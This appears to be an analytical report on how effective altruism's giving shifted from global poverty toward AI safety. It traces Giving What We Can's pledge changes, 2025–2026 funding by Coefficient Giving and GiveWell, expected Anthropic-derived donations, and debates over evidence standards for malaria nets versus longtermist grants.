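| Late 2014 | "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come" | Whatever they believe does most to improve lives, including the lives of animals and of people in rich countries |

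Read strictly, the 2011 pledge might not have covered malaria nets, which save lives but do not necessarily make anyone less poor. The second version clearly covered them and also allowed work on existential risk. Kaufman dates it to between 8 February and 3 June 2014, and could find no discussion of it from the time. The third version followed in early December, after weeks of argument. In 2020 the form gained blanks for the amount and the end date, and in 2022 it gained one for the start date, but the pledge's purpose has stayed the same.

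So existential risk entered the pledge through the change that nobody seems to have debated. Michelle Hutchinson, one of the four people who launched the Centre for Effective Altruism, ran the later consultation. She opened it with *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?* (2014), a post in which she wrote that the new wording would probably make no difference to donors who wanted to protect the future, since the pledge already covered people not yet born. It would matter more to donors who wanted to help animals.

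Some members had been funding work on existential risk even earlier. In the comments on *Should Giving What We Can change its pledge*, one reader said the organisation had accepted such gifts since at least 2011. Hutchinson believed members had given to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute for many years. They reasoned that a global catastrophe would also kill people in poor countries, so preventing one might be the best way to help them. There were probably few such donors. Of the 43 charities listed, MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, ranked 42nd by the amount the 644 members had given.

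This interpretation surprised some readers. One had taken "now and in the years to come" to mean that members would keep donating in future years. Another, whom Hutchinson called Paul, thought the interpretation was plausible in some cases and a stretch in others, and warned that many people would see it as "an intentional misrepresentation". A supporter of the new wording admitted to having "taken advantage of the ambiguity" to fund work on existential risk. The early 2014 change therefore does badly on openness, one of the four tests of value drift, while the change later that year does much better.

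### The consultation of October 2014

Hutchinson's main reason for a broader pledge was that the movement was about to grow. Singer and MacAskill both had books on effective altruism coming out within a year, and she feared that the term would be watered down as more people heard it. She thought that a standard first step of giving 10% to the most effective charities would turn enthusiasm into action. She also thought that separate organisations for separate causes seemed to ask people to commit to one cause and exclude the others, which she called "antithetical to effective altruism". If a member came to believe that ending factory farming did more good than fighting poverty, she would rather support them than make them leave.

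She considered two alternatives. Another organisation could have run a pledge open to all causes, but it would have had to recreate the website, membership systems and credibility that Giving What We Can had built over several years. Giving What We Can could also have offered two pledges. It had once tried this with a "Give More Tomorrow" pledge for people expecting a pay rise, but that only confused people. Hiding the second pledge in a corner of the website would have reduced the confusion, but it would also have defeated the purpose of a pledge, which was to have people "stand up and be counted".

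Hutchinson assured anyone worried about the poor that the organisation's "mission, vision, values and branding would remain the same", that its events would still be about extreme poverty, and that it would evaluate only poverty charities, a category that already included some climate charities. The organisation had an advantage over others in work on poverty, which also gave people something concrete to care about. The staff and trustees were all inclined to make the change.

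### Gregory's objection

The most popular reply came the next day from a commenter whom another reader called Gregory, probably Gregory Lewis, who posts on the forum under his full name. His comment scored 25, compared with 22 for Hutchinson's post.

Gregory argued that nearly all morally serious people approve of giving large sums to the desperately poor, but far fewer approve of the movement's other causes. He concluded that Giving What We Can could attract people who liked evidence and generosity but did not accept the rest of effective altruism. He valued these half-committed members because they might stop the movement from becoming an "insular, epistemically overconfident and morally arrogant monoculture". He also wanted a pledge for supporters of every cause, but thought someone else should run it.

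He also doubted that the assurance could last, and asked how an organisation open to all causes could keep the slogan "Join us in the fight against global poverty". He feared that its mission would be "incrementally hollowed out" to make room for people who saw poverty as a distraction. Otherwise, he thought, insiders who no longer believed in the mission might keep it up half-heartedly as an "atavistic facade".

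Hutchinson replied on 25 October. She agreed that the fight against poverty gave the organisation much of its credibility, but did not think that admitting other good causes would damage it. She thought it unfair to suggest that members who gave to the Future of Humanity Institute did not care deeply about poverty. She thought they still believed that treating malaria was hugely important and very effective. She expected future members who gave to other causes to feel the same way, so she did not expect them to draw the organisation away from poverty. Her reply did not address Gregory's worry that people who care about malaria can still prefer that an organisation spend its limited staff time on something they consider more important.

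### What members said and what happened to their pledges

Before she posted publicly, Hutchinson asked members for their views on Facebook and by email, and their answers were "around evenly split". A member called Arrowind remembered a lot of unhappiness in the Facebook group and felt that the staff meant to push the change through, which Hutchinson denied. Nobody could be sure what the whole membership thought. Some commenters expected opponents to be the most likely to speak up, while others had felt awkward about disagreeing. One pointed out that a poll of members would leave out anyone who had disliked the old pledge too much to sign it.

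Several people who had refused to sign said they would join under the new wording. Some of them already gave to poverty charities but did not want to promise never to change their minds. Critics answered that signatures from people who already gave would bring in little new money.

AlasdairGives, a member who strongly opposed the change, had joined because the pledge was about poverty. He wanted to help living people in demonstrable ways, and did not want to lend credibility to causes he found doubtful. He also predicted that if many new members gave to other causes, they would wonder why the organisation's researchers studied only poverty, and the research would shift towards those causes too.

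The new wording applied to people who joined from then on. Hutchinson had said that existing members, who had signed up to fight poverty, could choose whether to accept the broader purpose. The change did not immediately bring in many donors to other causes. Membership more than doubled in 2014, from 391 to about 850, but much of the rise at the end of the year came from a New Year's campaign that a group of Cambridge students had started on their own. The organisation's director of community counted 83 people who joined through that campaign in December and January, seven of whom said they would give to causes other than poverty. About seven more such donors joined by other routes.

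In an earlier exchange on LessWrong, a reader suggested writing "persons" instead of "people" in the pledge, so that it would include donors to animal causes without putting off more conservative donors. Another reader replied that this would trick people, and that even "others" would be "a little deceptive". Giving What We Can eventually chose "others", but Hutchinson stated plainly in the post that the word included animals.

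### Giving What We Can in 2025 and 2026

The assurance did not last. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) describes the group's goal as "a world without preventable suffering or existential risk", calls its donation platform "worldview-diverse", and counts AI safety among the causes its community has supported. A menu on the group's *Recommendations* page, which lists existential risk beside global health and animal welfare, has replaced the old slogan about global poverty.

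Giving What We Can has also stopped evaluating poverty charities itself. Its researchers now assess other organisations' evaluations, and it does not plan to resume its own in 2026. *GWWC's 2025 charity recommendations* lists six options in global health, two in animal welfare and two funds for reducing catastrophic risks. The organisation's current list, *Best Charities*, keeps the global health and animal welfare options, and its section on catastrophic risks describes grants for AI alignment, biosecurity and nuclear safety.

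Members' donations have changed less than the mission. According to Giving What We Can's *We're a global community giving part of our income*, 48% of pledge donations in 2025 went to global health and wellbeing, 14% to reducing catastrophic risks, 12% to animal welfare and 26% to other causes. In 2014, "the vast majority" had gone to global health and development, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*. But total giving has grown. Members had given a little over $5 million in all by the end of 2014, whereas Giving What We Can's pledgers and donors now record about $80 million a year. The organisation estimates that their gifts to global health prevent a child's death every three hours, or about 2,900 deaths a year.

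Gregory was therefore right that the mission would not survive, but wrong to expect a facade. Giving What We Can says openly that it supports several causes, and global health still receives more of its members' money than any other. This result may satisfy someone who cares how many children survive, but Giving What We Can is no longer the organisation devoted to the poor that others wanted.

It is less clear that the new pledge caused the change, as AlasdairGives had predicted it would. Giving What We Can merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2016, and Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* admits that it then received relatively little staff time until 2020, when the Centre hired someone to run it. At some point in the next two years, it announced on its front page that it had "found four high-impact cause areas", which it later regretted because it had not done the research this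 implied. The merger and the relaunch might have broadened the mission even if the pledge had not changed. But a pledge limited to poverty would have been an obstacle, since the organisation would have had to explain why it recommended charities that its members had not promised to support.

*Our mistakes* also covers smaller matters, such as a sign-up form that was broken for two weeks, but does not mention the 2014 assurance.

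### What pledges and missions commit people to

The pledge is a promise by the member, who also chooses where the money goes, so Giving What We Can did not take money from any poverty charity by changing the wording. A member who signed in 2011 and never accepted the new version still has a duty to fight poverty in developing countries. If that member now gives the whole tenth to AI safety, they can claim to have kept their word only by arguing that this is the best way to fight poverty, and most people who heard the pledge would not have understood it that way. Members who accepted the new version differ from Parfit's nobleman, who made his wife promise never to release him, because Giving What We Can offered to release them from the original promise.

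Members have long disagreed about how strictly to interpret the pledge. During the consultation, a commenter reported that one member had openly said he did not feel constrained by its "literal text". Another commenter thought that anyone who broke a solemn lifelong pledge should lose their good standing in the community. The organisation's rule was milder and let people who could no longer keep the pledge stop being members. Many may have stopped giving without saying so. Giving What We Can can see the donations of only about 30% of its pledgers, and has what it calls weak evidence that a large proportion of the others are not meeting their pledge. These lapses may have reduced donations to the poor more than the change of wording did.

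An organisation's mission creates weaker duties. Its staff must spend money on the purpose for which donors gave it, but they can adopt a new purpose if they say so. Hutchinson's assurance was more than an ordinary mission statement, because she offered it to people who were deciding whether to accept the new pledge. At least one commenter opposed the new pledge at first but dropped the objection after reading that the focus on poverty would stay. But Hutchinson wrote "we plan to continue", and a plan made in 2014 cannot bind every later director. People who relied on her assurance could fairly expect an explanation when the plan changed, but they had no right to stop the change.

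### Implicit promises

Most outsiders never signed a pledge or read a consultation, but came to expect effective altruists to keep helping the poor after hearing about malaria nets in a talk or a newspaper. Oliver Habryka, the grantmaker who wrote of "implicit promises", gave this expectation as his main reason that the movement should not work on longtermism alone.

Habryka wrote of violating promises, though Techdirt describes his concern as one about the movement's public image. Unlike damage to an image, violating a promise would be wrong even if nobody noticed. In the same discussion, he said he would prefer a separate longtermist community that he could invest in without diluting his efforts. That preference is consistent with taking the promise seriously, since people who start a new community under a new name do not inherit the expectations that the old one created.

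Another member strongly objected that effective altruism belongs to people with different but compatible values, and that nobody gets to tell the community what to value. On this view, the movement funds malaria nets because many members want to, and it doesn't need a promise to justify doing so. Habryka agreed that he did not want to force his values on anyone. He also distinguished what he cared about for its own sake from what he supported as part of a bargain with people who cared about other things.

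His argument is plausible if the movement's leaders knew what people expected, encouraged it, and saw people act on it by donating or changing careers. The outreach of 2013 to 2016 largely meets these conditions, and several leaders had by then written that poverty was the easier cause to explain. The argument does not apply to someone who joined in 2023 through a course on AI safety. It also does not obviously apply to the families who receive the nets, since nobody promised them anything, although they would lose the most if the funding stopped.

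Cause neutrality does not rule out keeping such a promise. MacAskill's definition of effective altruism lets people pursue the most good within moral limits, and keeping one's word can be one of those limits. But a longtermist who funds malaria nets only to keep a promise has a different aim from the donors who first heard it, and may spend as little as the promise allows. Habryka gave no amount and no end date for the promise. If the movement gave 95% of its money to AI safety and the rest to malaria nets, its leaders could claim to have kept their word, but few of the people who joined in 2013 to fight poverty would agree.

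## Where the money has gone

In 2025 the movement's funders together gave more to global health than to reducing catastrophic risks such as dangerous AI, but the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, gave more to reducing those risks. This is why two people could describe the movement's money so differently in November 2026. Robinson told AFP, in an interview carried by eNCA, that for many years global health and development had received "much more money than AI". Davis wrote in Jacobin that Coefficient Giving had made about $840 million in grants in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to "long-term and existential risk", overwhelmingly to AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development.

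### The largest funder alone

Davis's figures come from a website announced in the forum post *EA Grants Database*. The site uses a script to collect the grants that large funders publish, so it omits any they have kept private or not yet listed. In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reported that Coefficient Giving had directed over $1 billion in 2025, at least $160 million more than Davis counted.

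Incomplete grant lists have misled people before. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* estimated GiveWell's 2025 grants by doubling its first-half total, and concluded that AI and other longtermist priorities were crowding out global health. Readers replied that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more than this estimate. They also warned that Coefficient Giving's public list might be missing up to half of its 2025 grants for reducing catastrophic risks. The author added the missing money and stopped endorsing some of the original conclusions.

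Davis can be checked against Coefficient Giving's own totals. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) puts grants for people and farm animals at over $400 million, which leaves roughly $600 million for everything else. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for AI and $65 million for biosecurity, or $416 million together. The AI figure covers technical safety research, security and training new people for the field, so it may leave out some policy grants.

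Luke Moore (2026), who coordinates fundraising groups for Giving What We Can, separately estimated in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that about 50% of Coefficient Giving's 2025 money went to catastrophic risks, 35% to global health and 10% to animal welfare. On a total of $1 billion, that is about $500 million for catastrophic risks and $350 million for global health.

Davis's $490 million for long-term causes therefore looks about right, but $150 million for global health is probably too low. Unpublished grants or the choice of categories could account for much of the difference. The $400 million for people and animals helped pay for sickle cell tests, cheaper tuberculosis drugs and air pollution monitors in Ghana, some of which might be filed under science or the environment in a database. It also paid for campaigns to legalise apartment buildings in California, which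 do little for the global poor.

Davis is right about the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which spent more on catastrophic risks than on global health by either estimate. The ratio was about 3.3 to 1 on Davis's figures and 1.4 to 1 on Moore's.

### All the funders together

Robinson was talking about the whole movement. Moore's memo covers more than 70 organisations that raise or direct donations on the movement's principles, and puts their combined total at about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024.

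Adding up such totals risks counting the same dollar twice, because Coefficient Giving pays for many of the grants that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* puts the total it raised from February 2025 to January 2026 at $616 million, of which $100 million came from Coefficient Giving and $516 million from individual donors, including family foundations. Moore credits GiveWell with about $490 million and confirmed to a reader that this figure excludes Coefficient Giving's money.

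Moore's percentages then give the following amounts for 2025, in millions of dollars:

| Source of the money | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 350 (35%) | 500 (50%) |
| GiveWell's other donors | 490 | 490 (100%) | 0 |
| Everyone else | 490 | 196 (40%) | 98 (20%) |
| All funders | 1,980 | 1,036 (52%) | 598 (30%) |

Global health received about 1.7 times as much as all catastrophic risks combined, and its lead over AI alone was even larger. The gap had been wider in 2024, when catastrophic risks received about 20% of the total. This count supports Robinson's view.

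Moore calls the percentages rough and worked them out with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Some funders that support AI safety did not share their figures, including one that probably gives more than $10 million a year. But global health is ahead by more than $400 million, so rounding and a few missing funders are unlikely to reverse the result.

Counting money spent instead of money raised would narrow global health's lead. GiveWell directed $427 million of grants and donations in its 2025 year, including $128 million from Coefficient Giving and $299 million from other donors. Using $299 million instead of $490 million lowers the global health total to about $845 million, which is still well ahead.

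The result depends much more on who counts as part of the movement. More than 35,000 people gave through GiveWell in 2025, and many of them may never have called themselves effective altruists. If none of their money is counted, global health received about $546 million and catastrophic risks $598 million. Global health comes out ahead if at least a ninth of their money is attributed to the movement, but the share must be a good deal larger to support Robinson's "much more".

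The boundary is unclear on the other side too. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* pointed out that randomised trials and evidence-based aid are older than effective altruism. Most of the money for charities that effective altruists admire may come from funders these totals leave out.

### Dollars and shares since 2012

The team that became Coefficient Giving had not funded any AI safety work by 2012. It began doing so in 2015, and by 2025 about 35% of its money went to AI, which by this measure is a large shift toward longtermism.

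Funding for global health has also grown since then. Members of Giving What We Can had given little more than $5 million in total by the end of 2014, whereas the movement's funders directed about $1 billion to global health in 2025 alone. Although global health's share of the movement's money has fallen from nearly all to about half, families who need malaria nets are much better off because the total has grown from a few million dollars to about $2 billion.

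Funding for the older causes again moved in opposite directions in dollars and as a share of the total between 2024 and 2025. Coefficient Giving's grants for AI and biosecurity rose from $198 million to $416 million, while its total rose from about $650 million to $1 billion. Funding for all its other work therefore grew from about $452 million to $584 million, but fell from 70% of the total to 58%. A critic who says the older causes' share shrank and a defender who says their funding grew by over $130 million would both be right.

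There was little sign that global health was losing money to other causes between 2022 and 2024, a period that began with the collapse of FTX. According to a commenter on the historical data, grants for global health fell by 9%, while those for long-term causes fell by 13% and those for animal welfare by 23%.

The sudden rise in 2025 came almost entirely from Coefficient Giving. GiveWell's donors gave nothing to catastrophic risks. Among the remaining funders, the share for such risks fell from 30% to 20% while total giving grew from about $340 million to $490 million, so the amount for those risks went from about $102 million to $98 million. This resembles the imaginary movement in which one donor's decisions changed the totals while most other people carried on as before.

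Although budgets for global health grew, the poor might have received still more if Coefficient Giving had never funded work on AI. Berger acknowledges in the letter that Coefficient Giving still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", so some of the money for AI would probably have gone to other causes. Nobody can say how much, because its donors might have given away less each year if they had not been worried about AI.

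### How Coefficient Giving divides its budget

Under its policy of worldview diversification, Coefficient Giving divides its budget between different moral and empirical outlooks, the "worldviews" in Berger's letter. One might hold that donors should help living people through methods with a strong track record. Another might hold that protecting future generations matters more, even when nobody can measure the results.

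Suppose a donor with $100 million thinks there is a 10% chance that the second outlook is right. If it is, each dollar spent on AI safety does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets. If it is wrong, the money spent on AI safety does no good. A dollar spent on AI safety therefore has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000, or 100 times that of a dollar spent on nets. A donor who simply maximised expected value would give the whole $100 million to AI safety, despite being 90% sure that it would achieve nothing.

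A donor who diversifies sets aside part of the budget for each outlook and looks for the best projects within each. This limits the damage if one outlook turns out to be wrong. It also avoids giving more money to a field whose best projects are already fully funded.

Within a part of the budget, Coefficient Giving tries to equalise marginal returns, which means moving money to better uses until the last dollar given to each kind of work does about the same amount of good. Berger wrote that they do this within causes and only "sometimes" across them.

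Coefficient Giving can compare health grants because it measures them in a common unit. Until July 2026, a grant had to do about 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), its staff lowered the threshold to about 1,000 times, which for a health project means adding a year of healthy life for $100 instead of $50. They estimated that the new threshold equalled 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell still required 6. GiveWell was therefore turning away projects better than some that Coefficient Giving would now accept, and moving money to GiveWell would do more good at no extra cost.

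No common unit exists for comparing malaria grants with AI safety grants. Any estimate of the years of life an AI safety grant will save depends on guesses about the chance of disaster and on how much future people count, and people who prioritise global poverty disagree on these questions with those who prioritise the long-term future. Coefficient Giving's leaders and donors therefore divide money between the two causes largely by judgement.

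Even Berger and his colleague Otis disagree about how far the idea of diversification extends. Berger thinks GiveWell's grants add modestly useful diversification because they are safer and better supported by evidence than much of Coefficient Giving's own health work. Otis, who is named in the same post, thinks the comparison of funding bars already accounts for this.

Under this policy, Coefficient Giving could move half its money to reducing catastrophic risks without giving up its aim. But the policy sets no minimum for spending on the poor, so the organization's leaders could also cut the health budget if they became more confident in longtermism.

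### The aid cuts of 2025

The 2025 cuts to foreign aid tested whether the movement would still respond to an emergency among the global poor. Health programmes received orders to stop work, lost promised payments and laid off staff. GiveWell approved 25 grants worth $53 million specifically to meet urgent needs the cuts had created. According to its metrics report, 53% of this money went to preventing malaria, 14% to treating it, 13% to treating malnutrition and 11% to treating syphilis. Some grants bought supplies or kept programmes running. Others paid for advisers to governments, or guaranteed payments that might otherwise not have arrived.

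The $53 million was about an eighth of what GiveWell directed that year, though its staff said the cuts affected most of the programmes they fund. GiveWell's fundraising rose by 49%, but the amount it directed rose by only 8%, partly because it now tries to start each year with enough money to cover that year's grants. Moore was unsure how much of the increase in donations was due to the cuts.

Funding for GiveWell's four top charities, which include the Against Malaria Foundation, fell by 59% to $125 million, while funding for other programmes more than tripled to $303 million. GiveWell's staff attribute the shift to what the top charities needed that year and say their opinion of those charities has not changed. They expect the grants they made in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives.

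Coefficient Giving responded on a larger scale in September 2026, when it launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries decide which donor-funded health programmes to keep and how to pay for them. Neither organisation could replace the governments that had withdrawn, but their responses show that they have not lost interest in the poor.

### The expansion of 2026

Coefficient Giving is now expanding its work on both global health and AI so quickly that the 2025 figures already look out of date. In July 2026 it raised its planned giving to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade. By then GiveWell had committed over $400 million in 2026, about as much as in the whole of 2025, and expected to approach or pass $1 billion by the end of the year (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support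 from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

Coefficient Giving then made the largest grant in its history, $212 million for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and GiveWell added $64 million. The grant counts against the claim that the bed-nets phase is over.

The AI safety budget is growing just as quickly. Coefficient Giving is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The total includes its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. Biosecurity has received more than $150 million so far this year.

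If these plans hold, Coefficient Giving will promise roughly equal sums to GiveWell and to AI safety. GiveWell's other donors would add almost $500 million if they matched their 2025 giving, so Robinson's claim should still hold for money promised in 2026. It may hold only narrowly for money granted, because GiveWell expects to grant about $1 billion from all its donors, and some of what they give may not reach programmes until later years.

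Staff at Coefficient Giving call the extra money for GiveWell "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", but they intend to keep increasing AI grants for as long as they find good ones. A critic could reasonably suspect that AI funding will pull ahead once the surge ends.

Much of the surge has to do with AI. Coefficient Giving's staff expect a wave of new donors, many of them rich because of AI, and want charities to be large enough to use their money. They also think that powerful AI, if handled safely, could make the world so much richer that poor people will need less charity later, which is a reason to help them sooner. Belief in rapid AI progress has increased the money for malaria nets in 2026, though it could become a reason to spend less on them in the 2030s. If AI companies prosper but poor countries do not, families in those countries may still need help after the surge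 has ended.

The new donors may never appear. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says the money available for this work depends on the value of some very volatile assets, the share their owners soon give away, and the share of those gifts that goes to health and wellbeing. The organization's staff think the total is as likely to be far above their expectations as to be low or zero.

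### Anthropic's fortunes

Much of the expected money would come from Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources:

- **The company.** Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. It has not announced when the fund will start giving money away.
- **Employees.** About half the staff have joined a donation programme and have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each that newer employees pledge, which could bring in another $53 billion.
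- **The founders.** The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the initial offering price of $83 a share. The company's filing calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients.

If the founders gave away 2% of their $112 billion each year, that would be about $2.2 billion, more than all the movement's funders distributed in 2025. Moore acknowledges that such giving could completely change the split between health and AI funding.

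But a large pledge can produce much smaller donations. If Anthropic's shares lose half their value, the founders give away half of what they promised, and a tenth of that goes to global health, the $112 billion becomes $2.8 billion. Spread over ten years, that is $280 million a year, less than GiveWell's donors gave in 2025. Most employees also cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares before spring 2027. Those who move shares into donor-advised funds can leave them there, because no law requires the funds to pay charities a minimum amount each year.

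There are only hints about which causes will benefit. Moore reports that Dario Amodei, who now denies belonging to the movement, took the 10% Pledge as a student. Moore also reports that others among the newly wealthy have given to GiveWell for years. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, recounts that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan once discussed on a car journey which charities could do the most good. Singer told Pollard that the money was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. The head of a wild animal charity expects a good deal of new support for animals. The US Treasury secretary said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

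Anthropic's corporate giving so far is not very encouraging for the global poor. Canelakes lists $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in non-profits to help them use AI. The company has also given $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of this money came from the founders' pledges, so it may be a poor guide to what they will fund.

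### Conflicts of interest

An effective altruist who expects a donation of Anthropic shares has a reason to want the company to do well. This creates a conflict of interest, because the movement also funds people to judge whether AI companies are safe and whether governments should restrain them. A research group might soften its criticism of Anthropic, or avoid calling for a pause in AI development, for fear of losing future donors, which would support Williams's charge.

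The personal ties are close as well. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is Dario Amodei's sister. She is also married, eNCA reports, to GiveWell's co-founder Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic too. Coefficient Giving also recruits people whom AI companies want to hire for safety work, some of whom could earn millions of dollars a year at those companies.

Coefficient Giving and its main donors have taken some precautions against conflicts of interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to Pollard, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 so they would not profit personally. They did not name the non-profit, so outsiders cannot tell which causes now depend on the shares. In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would give the Against Malaria Foundation any equity from its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies. This is a sensible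 choice because the foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, has no say in AI regulation.

These measures cover shares that the funder and its donors already own, but not donations that other people hope to receive. Coefficient Giving increased its 2026 spending partly because it expects AI fortunes to pay for global health work later. A law that halted the development of more powerful AI could therefore make the world safer but leave less money for malaria nets.

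A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone has made a biased decision. Better evidence would come from comparing how funders treat equally strong proposals from Anthropic's critics and supporters, before and after the share sale. Few outsiders could do this, because funders seldom publish the proposals they reject.

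## Whether speculative and policy grants meet the founding standard of evidence

GiveWell published *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* in August 2011, less than four months before effective altruism got its name. In it, Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell's staff generally preferred strong evidence that a gift would do a lot of good to weak evidence that it would do far more. Grants for AI safety do not meet that standard, because nobody has strong evidence of how much they reduce the danger from AI. Some policy grants for the global poor come close to meeting it.

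Effective altruism's early charities did not guarantee results, so critics who say the movement no longer gives reliably must mean something weaker than a guarantee. A donor can reasonably call a charity reliable if its results are usually close to the estimates and someone would find out when they were not.

### How GiveWell estimates the cost of saving a life

In December 2024 GiveWell recommended a $96 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for about 35 million nets in four African countries. In GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, its staff illustrate their method with an imaginary $1 million spent in Nigeria:

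1. A net costs less than $5 to buy and deliver, but some nets go unused and many protect older people. Reaching one child under five therefore costs about $20, and $1 million reaches about 49,500 children.
2. About 22% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves 38,500.
3. The nets protect these children for about 1.2 years.
4. Malaria would otherwise kill about 0.68% of them each year.
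5. The nets prevent about 55% of those deaths.

Multiplying these figures (38,500 × 1.2 × 0.0068 × 0.55) gives about 170 deaths prevented, at roughly $5,875 each.

GiveWell's staff then compare the nets with a benchmark, the good done by giving the same money as cash to very poor people. Counting only the young children's lives saved, the nets do about 6 times as much good. Including older people's lives saved and children's higher later incomes raises this to about 12 times. The staff then add 53% for other benefits, subtract 4% for doubts about the charity, and subtract 15% because other funders might have paid for the nets. The result is 12 × 1.53 × 0.96 × 0.85, or about 15 times the benchmark. Their final estimate is about $4,300 per life saved.

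Randomised trials mainly support the fifth step. The other figures come from surveys, models and judgement, and the comparison with cash also requires a moral view about how to weigh a child's life against a higher income. The death rate from malaria is especially uncertain. The nets would do 7 times as much good as cash if the rate were 0.34%, and 22 times as much if it were 1.02%. GiveWell then required at least 8 times. It warns that its estimates "should not be taken literally", and its staff recently concluded from new research that one cash programme was three to four times as good as they had thought.

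GiveWell's staff also review old grants to see how accurate their estimates were. Their *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes a $17 million grant to New Incentives, which pays caregivers in northern Nigeria to have infants vaccinated. The staff had expected the grant to prevent about 4,000 deaths and now think it prevented 8,000, mostly because the programme cost half as much per child as they had assumed.

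Another grant, for chlorine dispensers beside water sources, did much worse. GiveWell expected about half of the people there to use them, but only about a sixth did. The charity's monitoring had missed the problem, partly because its staff had not followed their written procedures for choosing households and reading the chlorine tests. GiveWell discovered it when a separate study in Kenya found much lower chlorine use, and then paid an outside group to check.

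So GiveWell's estimates can be wrong by a factor of two or three even for well-studied programmes. But its staff found these errors and could apply what they learned to later grants.

Researchers have checked malaria nets more directly. Because provinces in the Democratic Republic of the Congo receive nets at different times, they could compare nearby households on either side of a provincial border when only one side had recently received them. The distribution campaigns reduced both malaria infections and child deaths, according to GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*. That grant, which GiveWell and Coefficient Giving funded together in 2026, should prevent about 67,000 deaths, at roughly $4,100 per death prevented. Coefficient Giving (2026) reports that without the grant, 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have had no funding for their next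 campaigns.

### The longtermist calculation

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, compared malaria nets with work to prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. They assumed that nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. For AI safety they assumed that:

- There is a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the next century. They considered this very cautious, since experts tended to say 1% to 10%.
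- Well-chosen spending of $1 billion would prevent 1% of such catastrophes.
- About 10²⁴ people (a trillion trillion) are still to come.

Spending $1 billion would then reduce the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Each $100 would reduce it by one in a trillion, which is worth a trillion lives (10²⁴ ÷ 10¹²).

The figure of 10²⁴ depends on small chances that people will settle other planets or create conscious digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill worried that their argument would rest entirely on such scenarios, so they repeated the calculation with much smaller populations. The smallest, 10¹⁴, corresponds to ten billion people living on Earth in each century for the next million years.

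The calculation only multiplies its inputs, so making any one of them a thousand times smaller makes the answer a thousand times smaller. The table shows how many lives $100 would save under different assumptions.

| People still to come | Original inputs | Any one other input 1,000 times smaller | 0.001% chance of catastrophe, and $1 billion prevents 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 10 million |
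| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

AI safety beats the 0.025 lives saved by malaria nets everywhere except in the bottom right-hand corner. Greaves and MacAskill thought it unreasonable to accept all three of that case's pessimistic figures together, but acknowledged that others disagree.

If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, $100 would save only 0.00003 lives if spent on finding more asteroids and 0.02 if spent on preventing pandemics, both fewer than if it were spent on bed nets. Of the three causes, only AI safety still looks better than nets, and it is also the one for which Greaves and MacAskill found "no hard quantitative evidence". For asteroids, astronomers can at least count the ones they have found and estimate how many remain.

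### Why rough estimates need a discount

Karnofsky warned in 2011 against trusting a high estimate just because it was high. He pointed out that a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not as good as an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. He also adapted Singer's example of the drowning child. Suppose someone can save the child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but wildly guesses that giving $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. If they compared only the estimates, they would let the child drown and fund the research instead.

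Karnofsky's targets included people who said that charities preventing human extinction must be best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. But his dispute with MacAskill had begun over a health charity. In 2010 MacAskill recommended Deworm the World, which treats children for parasitic worms, without first finding out whether its advocacy worked. He calculated that even if the 26% of its budget spent on advocacy and other costs achieved nothing, the rest would provide a year of healthy life for about $4.60. Karnofsky thought such calculations gave too much weight to rough figures. They therefore disagreed about standards of evidence before longtermism had much influence on the movement's giving.

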